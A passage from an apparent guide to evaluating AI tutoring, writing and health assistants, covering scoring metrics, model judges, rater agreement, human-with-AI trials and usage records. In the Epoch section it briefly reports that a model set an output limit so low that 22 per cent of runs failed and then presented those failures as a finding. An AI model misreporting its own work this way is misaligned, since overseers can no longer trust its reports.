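F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall) = 0.4375 / 0.675 ≈ 0.65

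In terms of counts, F0.5 = (1.25 × correct edits) / (1.25 × correct edits + wrong edits + 0.25 × missed edits). One wrong edit therefore adds as much to the denominator as four missed edits. F1 weights wrong and missed edits equally.

The choice can determine which tool scores higher. For example, the assistant above could be compared with one that proposes more edits to the same essay, getting 11 out of 20 right.

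| Assistant | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Busy | 11 | 9 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The case for F0.5 depends on an assumption about users. The organisers of CoNLL-2014, a contest in grammar correction, chose it because they thought people would accept a grammar checker only if its corrections were usually right. That is plausible for language learners, who may not be able to recognise a bad correction and could end up with more errors than they started with. It is less plausible for a fluent writer checking a job application, who can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion but would not want to miss a real mistake. The factor of four might be right for one of these users and badly wrong for the other. F0.5 would be the same whether users accepted every edit or ignored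 them all, so an evaluator would have to watch people use both assistants to find out.

The score also depends on who wrote the reference. If a student writes "she suggested me to apply", one editor may change it to "she suggested that I apply" and another to "she advised me to apply". Both are fine, but an assistant that makes the second change when the reference has the first is scored as making one wrong edit and missing another. If two of the cautious assistant's three "wrong" edits were good alternatives, crediting them would raise its F0.5 to 0.83. Collecting several references for each sentence helps, because ERRANT can then use whichever fits best, but no collection includes every good correction.

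### Judging longer text

Matching against a reference doesn't work for a rewritten page or a whole letter, because two good versions may hardly share a sentence. Evaluators use rubrics here as well. The items in a rubric for a reply to a customer might be that the letter states the right refund, answers each of the customer's questions and explains what happens next. The score is usually the share of items that the letters satisfy.

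An average score can be misleading, because a letter that satisfies nine items out of ten is useless if the tenth is the refund amount. It is better to decide beforehand which items are essential, and to report both the average and how many letters pass every essential item.

Model judges can grade longer text cheaply, but they can be biased. *Elmes* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that judges can be influenced by the order in which they see two answers, favour longer answers, and favour their own output. Evaluators can partly address these biases by showing every pair in both orders, checking whether scores rise with length, and avoiding judges from the same family as the model being tested. *Elmes* combines several judges and calibrates them against experts. The calibration is probably more important, since several judges can share a bias towards long answers.

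A judge's reliability depends on the model and the rubric. When Maurya and colleagues tried two small models as judges on MRBench, most of the correlations with the human labels were negative, though they used only one prompt and thought other models might do better. *CSTutorBench* reports that small models were too lenient, and it selects its judge by how closely it matched human grades. *MMTutorBench*, which has a separate rubric for each problem, reports that its judge is highly reliable. For the essay tool, a school or supplier could have teachers grade 200 comments, compare their grades with the judge's on each rubric question, and repeat the check whenever the judge model changes.

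### When graders disagree

Comparing a judge with teachers is useful only if the teachers agree with each other. Raw percentage agreement is a poor measure of this when one label is common. Suppose two graders each give "yes" to 80 replies out of 100 and "no" to 20. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on about 68 replies (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the graders agree on 84 replies, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

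Average kappa was 0.71 on the MRBench conversations that two people graded. Kochmar and colleagues report 0.64 on a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, for six organisers who graded the same 83 replies. By convention, both values indicate "substantial" agreement. The experts who rated LearnLM-Tutor reached only 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha.

Low agreement between raters can come from noise, which averaging their ratings reduces. If a single rating has a reliability of roughly 0.3, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.56, and the average of ten about 0.81.

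But experienced teachers may also disagree because they have different views of teaching. In one of the contest's conversations, Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies to share among 7 people, and each person is to get "the same number of each dessert". The student worked out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each, then objected that these numbers were not the same. GPT-4 replied that the numbers were correct, explained what the question meant, and added "Good job!" The human graders recorded that it had not recognised the mistake. One teacher could defend the reply because it explains the point the student had misread. Another could say that a reply to a student who has just argued the opposite should not begin with "That's correct!" More careful grading would not resolve this disagreement. The contest's programs did worse on this conversation than on any other,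 which Kochmar and colleagues attribute to the problem's ambiguous wording.

An evaluator can tell whether graders disagree because of noise or real differences in judgment by having them mark some of the same replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier marks. If graders contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each grader is consistent but differs from the others, the disagreement is real, and the average mark may reflect a kind of teaching that none of them believes in. In that case, it is more honest to report each group's marks separately or to use graders who share the school's approach.

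Graders can agree closely even when the rubric is bad. Maurya and colleagues trained their graders with a shared guide, and Kochmar and colleagues discussed and resolved their disagreements before grading the remaining replies. This is good practice, but high agreement then shows only that graders applied the rubric in the same way.

### More realistic tasks

People often distrust benchmarks because they suspect the tasks are too neat. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested this by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.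 Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, they tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be cautious about using models as judges.

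Seventeen points is a large gap between two models that look interchangeable on the index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an article on the October round, gives some reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers often limit themselves to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. In real tasks, models can also make damaging misjudgements that a neatly defined task gives them no chance to make. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

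These results come from a few tasks from one organisation, so they don't show that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Both sets of tasks are realistic, but they favour different models, so a buyer would do best to test models on the buyer's own work.

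Even with realistic tasks, the result is a model-alone score. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that an output which satisfies 65 per cent of the rubric is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix each mistake. The score does not include the time this takes. An editor might fix one draft in ten minutes but take longer to fix another with the same score than to write it from scratch. Epoch's study was designed to find out whether AI could do the job without a person, and it does that well. Most offices and nearly all schools are asking about people who use the AI, and realistic tasks do not help an evaluator learn what those people will do. The exception is a task that a model can complete by itself. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step.

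### Good uses for these tests

A model-alone test is most useful for rejecting a tool whose outputs are wrong or unsafe. The evaluator should set the limit on failures before seeing the results and apply it to serious failures separately, so that a tutor's friendly tone can't make up for false statements about maths. A result with no failures is stronger evidence when there are more test cases. If a tutor gives no harmful reply in 3,000 independent test conversations, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful conversations is below 0.1 per cent (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases). This holds only for conversations like those tested, and only if the grader would have noticed the harm.

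Developers also need to catch regressions, which are things that stop working after an update. The best way is to compare the old and new versions on the same inputs, one input at a time. Suppose an update to the essay tool makes the comments worse on 21 of 300 stored drafts and better on 12. The overall pass rate falls by 3 points, but if the update had no real effect on quality, a split at least this uneven among the 33 drafts whose results changed would happen about 16 per cent of the time. The developer should read the 21 drafts before deciding what to do. If most of them fail in the same way, there is probably a fault to fix, even though the drop in the pass rate could be due to chance.

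Finally, these tests can reduce a long list of models to the two or three worth trying with users. Evaluators can drop any model that is far behind on accuracy. From the rest, it makes sense to choose candidates that differ in ways that might matter to users, and not just the two with the highest scores. For a grammar tool, that could mean one version that suggests few corrections and one that suggests many, since F0.5 is based on an assumption about which is better for writers, and a trial can test that assumption.

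## Testing people and the model together on one task

A trial that compares two grammar tools with real writers can be small. Writers correct the same few essays with one tool or the other, and an editor marks the results. This supports the fourth claim in the earlier table, that people do better while using the system. It covers one task in one sitting, so it can't show what people learn or how often they would use the tool at home.

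### The same tasks under three conditions

An evaluator measures what the interaction adds or takes away by scoring the same tasks under three conditions: the model alone, people alone, and people with the model. If people aren't also tested alone, a good combined result may only mean that the tasks were easy. A poor combined result could come from a weak model or from how people used it, and the evaluator needs the score for the model alone to tell which problem to fix.

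Uplift is people's score with the model minus their score without it. Interaction loss is the model's score alone minus people's score with it. Complementarity means that people using the model score higher than either the people or the model alone. In the earlier essay example, the model averaged 82 alone and students averaged 74 with it, so the interaction loss was 8 points, the same as the uplift. There was no complementarity, because the students would have needed to average more than 82 with the model.

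A tool can be worth having without complementarity if a person has to take part in the task. Students have to write their own essays, for example, and patients have to notice their own symptoms. But if nobody needs to take part and the pair scores below the model by itself, that is a reason to let the model work alone and have someone check a sample of its output.

"People alone" can mean people with no tools, or people with whatever tools they would otherwise use. A buyer usually needs the second comparison, since students already have spellcheckers and search engines. Uplift will tend to look bigger when the comparison group has no tools.

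The evaluator also has to decide whether the same people work with and without the model. If each person answers a question alone and then again with the model, the study needs fewer people because each one serves as their own comparison. However, someone who has already struggled with a question may use the model differently from someone who has it from the start.

### ChatBench

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, applied the three-way design to 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They paid online workers $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. Each worker answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some workers tried each of these nine questions alone before opening the chat ("answer-first"), and the others went straight to the chat ("direct-to-AI"). The published data include 7,336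 conversations, some from pilots, but the results below come from the main study of 650 workers.

Here are the percentages of correct answers for the direct-to-AI group. A negative loss means that users scored higher than the model did alone.

| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Uplift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 14 | 7 |
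| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 29 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 29 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 6 | −7 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 88 | 86 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 64 | 62 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 41 | 46 | 6 | −5 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 62 | 67 | 21 | −5 |
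| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 49 | 72 | −7 | −23 |

People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios. People with Llama did only slightly worse than Llama alone in maths, partly because Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o and people sometimes caught them. In three rows, people with a model scored higher than either alone, but only by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance.

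Averaged over the subjects, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. With users, the gap shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI group and 5 in the answer-first group. Chang and colleagues point out that a small model running on the user's own device might be preferable if it does only slightly worse in practice.

The averages leave open whether the model's score on a particular question predicts how users will do on it. Chang and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.45 for the direct-to-AI group and 0.46 for the answer-first group. Noise lowers any correlation, and only a handful of users answered each question, so the researchers checked how much of the shortfall noise could explain. They simulated users whose chance of getting each question right was exactly the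 model's, with as many answers per question as in the real study. The correlation came out between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall. Adding the scores of people alone to the prediction raised the correlation to 0.63 at best. (Correlation across whole systems, which matters more to somebody choosing between products, is a separate problem for a later section.)

#### Why the format of the model test matters

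The model-alone scores in the table come from a free-text test. The researchers gave the model the question and its four options with no further instructions, and a second model extracted the answer from its reply. The more common method is to tell the model to reply with a single letter. Letter-only scores differed from the user-with-AI scores by an average of 21 points, and free-text scores by 10.

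GPT-4o answered 74 per cent of the elementary maths questions correctly when limited to a letter and 99 per cent in free text, while its users got 92 per cent. A language model writes its reply piece by piece and can build on what it has already written, so a one-letter limit prevents it from working through a calculation. In a chat it can write out the steps, and its users benefit from them. In conceptual physics, where there is little to calculate, GPT-4o scored 96 per cent with a letter and 97 per cent in free text.

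Any evaluator who can't afford a user trial can still cheaply improve a model test by matching it to the task the model will do in use. If an essay tool writes a paragraph of advice, the test should have the model write a paragraph of advice, with the same instructions and settings as the version students will use.

#### What went wrong in the conversations

Only 34 per cent of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in a benchmark, where the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

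Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which users of GPT-4o got a question wrong although the model alone had answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. The model gave the right answer in 36 per cent of these conversations, but the user submitted something else. It gave a wrong answer in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that a maths problem needed. GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so the percentages include its errors, but most of the failures clearly began before the user had a right answer to accept.

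Users sometimes improved on the model, too. When users correctly answered questions that a model nearly always got wrong by itself, the model had given the right answer in nearly half of the conversations, apparently because of how the user asked. The chatbots also helped users more often than they hurt them. In the answer-first group, 54 per cent of wrong answers became right after the chat, while 10 per cent of right answers became wrong.

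Disabling copy and paste probably enlarged the losses. Chang and colleagues did this to imitate a person whose question exists only in their head, which seems right for somebody wondering about a symptom. But a student with a worksheet will paste or photograph the question, and for that student the free-text score should be more accurate, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A trial of a homework helper should therefore allow pasting.

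### Medical advice

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine*. It describes a larger trial on a task where the question starts with the user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

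The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Control participants could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that informed the choice. The models also did the task alone, with the full text of each scenario.

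| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

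The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, so the uplift there was roughly zero. The uplift was negative for naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

These results look much worse than ChatBench's, where people nearly always did better with the chatbot than alone. The different baselines may explain part of the gap, since ChatBench's workers had no outside help when they answered alone, while Bean's control group could use the internet.

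#### Two breaks in communication

The first three rows of the table show that the loss happened in two stages. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.7 to 65.7 per cent when it had to rely on what users told it, and then about half of its correct suggestions did not appear in users' final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to see how this happened. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

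In two transcripts about bleeding around the brain, users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. A good doctor would have asked the first user about this, so the difference in advice may be due less to randomness than to the model's failure to ask.

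Users also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions users named at the end, 38.7 per cent were on the list, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The trial may exaggerate the problem for two reasons. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario, so they had to look up symptoms that a real patient would feel. An answer also counted as right if it included any condition on the list, which favours longer answers, and users wrote down only 1.33 conditions on average. This scoring problem doesn't affect the level-of-care results, which also show no benefit from the chatbots.

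### How the points get lost

People using an accurate model can score well below the model itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when the user tells it everything relevant, and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. Users tell it everything relevant 60 per cent of the time. They follow right advice 70 per cent of the time and reject wrong advice half the time. When they don't follow the advice, they use their own judgement, which is right 40 per cent of the time.

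1. The advice is right in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 81 per cent of conversations.
2. When the advice is right, 70 per cent of users adopt it and 40 per cent of the rest get there anyway, so 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 82 per cent end up right.
3. When the advice is wrong, half reject it and 40 per cent of those are right, so 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 per cent end up right.
4. Overall, users score 0.81 × 0.82 + 0.19 × 0.20 ≈ 70 per cent.

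The uplift is 30 points and the loss from the model's best score is 25. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Advice is right | Users' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 70% |
| Model is right 99% of the time when told everything | 83% | 72% |
| Model is right 80% of the time when told only part | 89% | 75% |
| Users tell it everything 90% of the time | 92% | 77% |
| Users adopt right advice 90% of the time | 81% | 80% |
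| Model is always right, whatever users tell it | 100% | 82% |

A benchmark that supplies every detail would measure only the change in the second row, from 95 to 99 per cent. That change removes four errors in five, which is a big improvement by the usual standards, but it raises users' results by less than 2 points. Getting people to act on good advice would help them almost as much as a perfect model would.

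The example assumes that people who reject the advice do as well as they would have alone. Real people probably reject advice more often on subjects they know something about, which would raise their score.

Giving the system every detail doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to judge how urgently a patient needed care, using descriptions written by real patients. The participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and judged the same case again. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8 to 54.2 per cent). The researchers had already entered the cases and showed participants the finished replies, so poor communication from user to system can't explain these results.

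Suppose that users in the invented example also answer before they see the advice. Only 40 per cent of those who start out wrong switch when the advice is right, and 70 per cent of those who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. If nobody abandons a right answer that the model agrees with, users score about 57 per cent instead of 70. People can trust advice too little as well as too much, and a trial needs some tasks where the model is right and some where it is wrong to show which is the bigger problem.

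### When the pair beats both

Research on complementarity began before chatbots. Chang and colleagues cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments). In it, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions, which is mildly encouraging for writing assistants. Most of the experiments used older systems, many of which gave a verdict that a person could only accept or overrule, so the average does not predict how well people will do with a tool that can explain itself and answer questions.

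Later results vary greatly by task. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with an assistant that looks up passages in a document. At all three model sizes, they were more accurate than the assistant alone. They could also open the document themselves, and when their first approach failed, they tried a more interactive one. Establishing complementarity would also require knowing how accurate people are with only the document. Users were not significantly more accurate with the largest model than with the middle-sized one, but they rated the largest most helpful. An evaluator who relied on ratings might therefore have paid for the larger model without gaining accuracy.

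Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices who had several 2025 models and plenty of time did far better on hard biology questions than novices with only the internet. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not using the models to their full capability.

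Uplift can be large in medicine too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without one. Medical students know which findings are worth mentioning and can judge whether a suggested disease fits. Most of Bean's participants could do neither, so results from one group are a poor guide to the other. Likewise, results for an AI tutor or writing tool tested with graduate students may not carry over to 14-year-olds.

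### Whether better models will remove the gap

ChatBench and Bean's trial both used models from 2024. Current models are far better, and the losses may have occurred only because the older models were weak. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either study with the leading models of late 2026, so the evidence has to come from related work.

A better model does not necessarily have a smaller loss. In ChatBench, GPT-4o averaged 85 per cent alone and 75 per cent with users, while Llama averaged 61 per cent alone and 67 per cent with users. GPT-4o had the larger loss, but people still scored higher with it than with Llama. Similarly, in the invented example, replacing a 95 per cent model with a 99 per cent one raises the users' score by 2 points but increases the loss from 25 points to 27. The user-with-AI score matters most to a buyer. The size of the loss is mostly useful to developers,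 as a measure of how much they could gain by improving the conversation instead of the model's knowledge.

There is good evidence that health chatbots could diagnose more accurately by interviewing users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put a chatbot in the Fitbit app and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions, all running on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed them before settling on a diagnosis. Among participants who reported what a clinician had told them, the interviewing versions were about 28 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. The participants had real symptoms, which is a major advantage over Bean's scenarios. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so the study covers only the first of the two breaks in communication.

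People also seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a chatbot that asks for context as more helpful than an ordinary one, although it sometimes delayed the answer by several turns.

Newer models don't reliably ask for more information before giving advice by default. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent three models from mid-2026 vague opening messages, such as one from a patient who has been throwing up and suspects food poisoning. The models gave home-care advice before learning anything more in 9 of 12 runs. With a short instruction to ask first, this fell to 0 of 12. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient, who has diabetes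 and has skipped an insulin dose. The test used four scripted cases, so it shows that models can fail in this way but doesn't estimate how often they do.

A recent dispute shows how a model-alone test can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test made the model choose a letter and did not let it ask questions. They tested five newer models both in that format and with messages written the way patients write, and attribute much of the failure to the format. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes a reply from OpenAI's health team, who reran the test with free responses and found that the model asked for more context in over 80 per cent of the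 worrying cases. Asking is right, but it helps only if the patient reads to the end of the message and answers, and none of these tests included patients.

Better models will probably remove much of the loss that comes from incomplete questions, since developers can train models to ask good questions. They are less certain to reduce the loss from advice that users receive but don't follow. A more persuasive model would help when it is right, but people might also follow it when it is wrong. Suppose users in the invented example adopt 90 per cent of right advice and reject only 10 per cent of wrong advice. Their score rises from 70 per cent to 77 because the advice is usually right. If only half of the advice were right, the same change in behaviour would lower their score from 51 per cent to 49. A developer who makes a tutor sound more confident should therefore repeat the user test, with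 special attention to the problems that the tutor gets wrong.

### Simulated users

A cheaper way to test conversations is to have another model play the user, as with the simulated students in the previous section. It matters less here that simulated users can't learn, because the test only measures whether the "user" ends up with the right answer. A simulated user could be useful if it left out the same details and ignored the same advice as a real user.

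Bean and colleagues repeated their own trial with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient who used lay language and had no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations between it and the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 34.5 per cent for real people. They chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for real people.

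The simulation was too optimistic, and it also poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. On level of care, real users did only slightly better in scenarios where simulated users did better, and on naming conditions there was no relationship at all. The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. An evaluator who relied on them would have missed both the size of the problem and the scenarios where it was worst.

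Chang and colleagues got better results by training a simulator on real conversations. They further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on the chats about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlations below compare each method's scores with those of real users, question by question.

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
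| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator was a worse predictor than the free-text test, which needs no simulated user. Its main fault was that it didn't make the mistakes people make. Training corrected much of this, and the trained simulator gave the best predictions in the table, although its advantage over the free-text test was small for Llama.

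*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises attempts to rerun psychology experiments with models in place of human participants. GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but models often exaggerated the effects and sometimes showed effects where the human participants had shown none. An uplift study on simulated users could likewise report a benefit that real users don't get.

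Simulating users saves only a modest amount of money on a single trial, although cost is the usual argument for it. At the advertised rates, the participants in Bean's trial cost about £2,900 and those in the main ChatBench study about $3,250 before bonuses and fees. Recruitment, ethical approval and the wait for results are probably bigger obstacles. They make simulation attractive to a developer who changes the essay tool every week and can't run a trial each time.

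Like simulated students, simulated users can reveal faults that would affect any user. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model should first train the simulator on real conversations about the same kind of task, then check it against real people whenever the model changes. Chang and colleagues tested their simulator on new questions but with the same two chatbots, so they don't know how well it would imitate people talking to a model that asks more questions or explains itself better. Testing the new version with a few dozen real users would warn the developer early if the simulator had gone out of date.

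## Reading usage records and user ratings

Once a tool is in service, recording what its users do costs almost nothing. These records support the third claim in the earlier table, that people use and like the system, but they don't show that people do better with it.

| Record | What it shows | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or clicking | Somebody looked | The position of a button; a teacher who checks |
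| Accepting a suggestion | Somebody chose it at that moment | Haste; the number of alternatives on screen |
| Editing accepted text | Somebody changed it | Poor suggestions, but also careful users |
| Likes and dislikes | The opinions of those who clicked | Who bothers to click, and when |
| Satisfaction scores | How respondents feel about the tool | Novelty; silence from people who gave up |
| Self-reported benefit | What respondents think the tool did for them | What they expected it to do |

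An evaluator can't correct for these influences by simply lowering the ratings. Yang warns of "novelty bias", in which people rate a system highly because it seems fancier than the alternative. But Yang also cites a longer study by Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in which people rated an AI tool as more useful after they got used to it.

### Three feedback systems in one English course

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Steven Coyne and colleagues, July 2026) describes a large deployment with unusually complete records, in a compulsory online English course for second-year students at a Japanese university. Students wrote seven graded essays of 200 to 250 words and could submit up to three drafts of each. After submitting a draft, they could open a feedback screen that highlighted each error, with one text box on what was wrong and another on what to do. The screen had no button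 for accepting a correction, so students had to make every change themselves.

The researchers compared three systems. In all of them, GPT-4o first corrected the draft, and they differed in how they turned the corrections into comments:

- The template system used ERRANT, the software described earlier for listing and classifying edits, and filled in a ready-made sentence for each type of error.
- The simple system gave GPT-4o the original and corrected sentences and had it write comments on the differences.
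- The atomic system first split the differences into the smallest possible edits, then had the model write one comment for each.

Students rotated equally among the three systems, switching with each essay. This works well for comparing reactions, because the same people rate every system and a generous rater affects all three equally. It would work poorly for comparing learning, because every student had used all three systems by the end of the course, so a better final essay could not be credited to any one of them.

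Four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience teaching English as a foreign language, graded a sample of 581 comments. They answered yes-or-no questions from a rubric, such as whether the comment was factually correct, whether it explained what was wrong and why, and whether a student could understand it. They also scored the highlighting and overall quality from 1 to 5.

### From 144,790 comments to 45 dislikes

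Most of the comments never reached a student.

| Stage | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 144,790 | 100% |
| Viewed | 19,470 | 13% |
| Rated | 597 | 0.4% |

Of the 1,899 students in the analysis, 49.76 per cent never opened the feedback. The rest viewed about 20 comments each, out of roughly 76 that the systems generated for a typical student over the course. Only 259 students rated anything, and 188 of them did so once. The other 71, fewer than 4 per cent of the class, supplied about two thirds of the ratings. Stronger students also tended to view more comments. Among students who looked at any comments on a draft, those at the B2 level of the European language scale viewed about eight, and those at the lowest level viewed about three.

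Likes made up 92 per cent of the ratings, but a class that found far fewer of the comments useful could produce the same figure. Suppose students view 10,000 comments and find 6,000 of them useful. They click "like" on 4.6 per cent of the useful ones and "dislike" on 0.6 per cent of the others, perhaps because a student who gets a useless comment just moves on. The result is 276 likes and 24 dislikes. As in the real course, 3 per cent of viewed comments receive a rating and 92 per cent of the ratings are likes, although students found only 60 per cent of the comments useful. If satisfied and dissatisfied students were equally likely to click, students would have found 92 per cent of the comments useful. We can't tell from the records which case is closer to the truth.

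The choice of denominator also affects how the three systems compare, so here they are by several measures. The teachers' figures come from a sample balanced across systems and levels of English, and the figures per 1,000 views are calculated from the published rating rates.

| | Template | Simple | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers: overall quality, out of 5 | 3.14 | 4.51 | 4.36 |
| Teachers: explains what is wrong and why | 28% | 99% | 98% |
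| Teachers: comprehensible | 98% | 91% | 92% |
| Students: share of ratings that were likes | 90.0% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Students: likes per 1,000 views | 31 | 27 | 25 |
| Students: dislikes per 1,000 views | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The template system has the lowest share of likes among its ratings but the most likes per view, because students gave its comments both likes and dislikes more often. A supplier could report whichever figure favoured its preferred system.

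### Do teachers and students judge different things?

Teachers rated the template system far below the other two, while students liked each of the three at least 90 per cent of the time. Much of the gap in teachers' ratings probably comes from the template system's lack of explanations. For "it depends of the weather", a template comment might contain only an instruction to change "of" to "on", while a model-written one would also include the explanation that "depend" takes "on". A student in a hurry to fix the draft may be equally happy with either.

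Coyne and colleagues also compared teachers' and students' judgements of individual comments. The teachers' mean score was 4.12 for comments that students liked and 3.83 for those they disliked (p = 0.0625). If teachers' scores had no relation to students' clicks, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. None of the yes-or-no questions showed a significant relation either. From these results, Coyne and colleagues suggest that teachers and students measure "fundamentally different constructs".

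This may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. A non-significant difference is not evidence of no relation, especially with so few dislikes (45 in the published breakdown by system). If teachers' scores have an SD of 1 point, and the sample included all 45 disliked comments and about 200 liked ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.03 to 0.61. That range includes both zero and a gap nearly half as large as the one teachers saw between the template system and the others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.29 points, the researchers would have needed about 190 comments of each kind.

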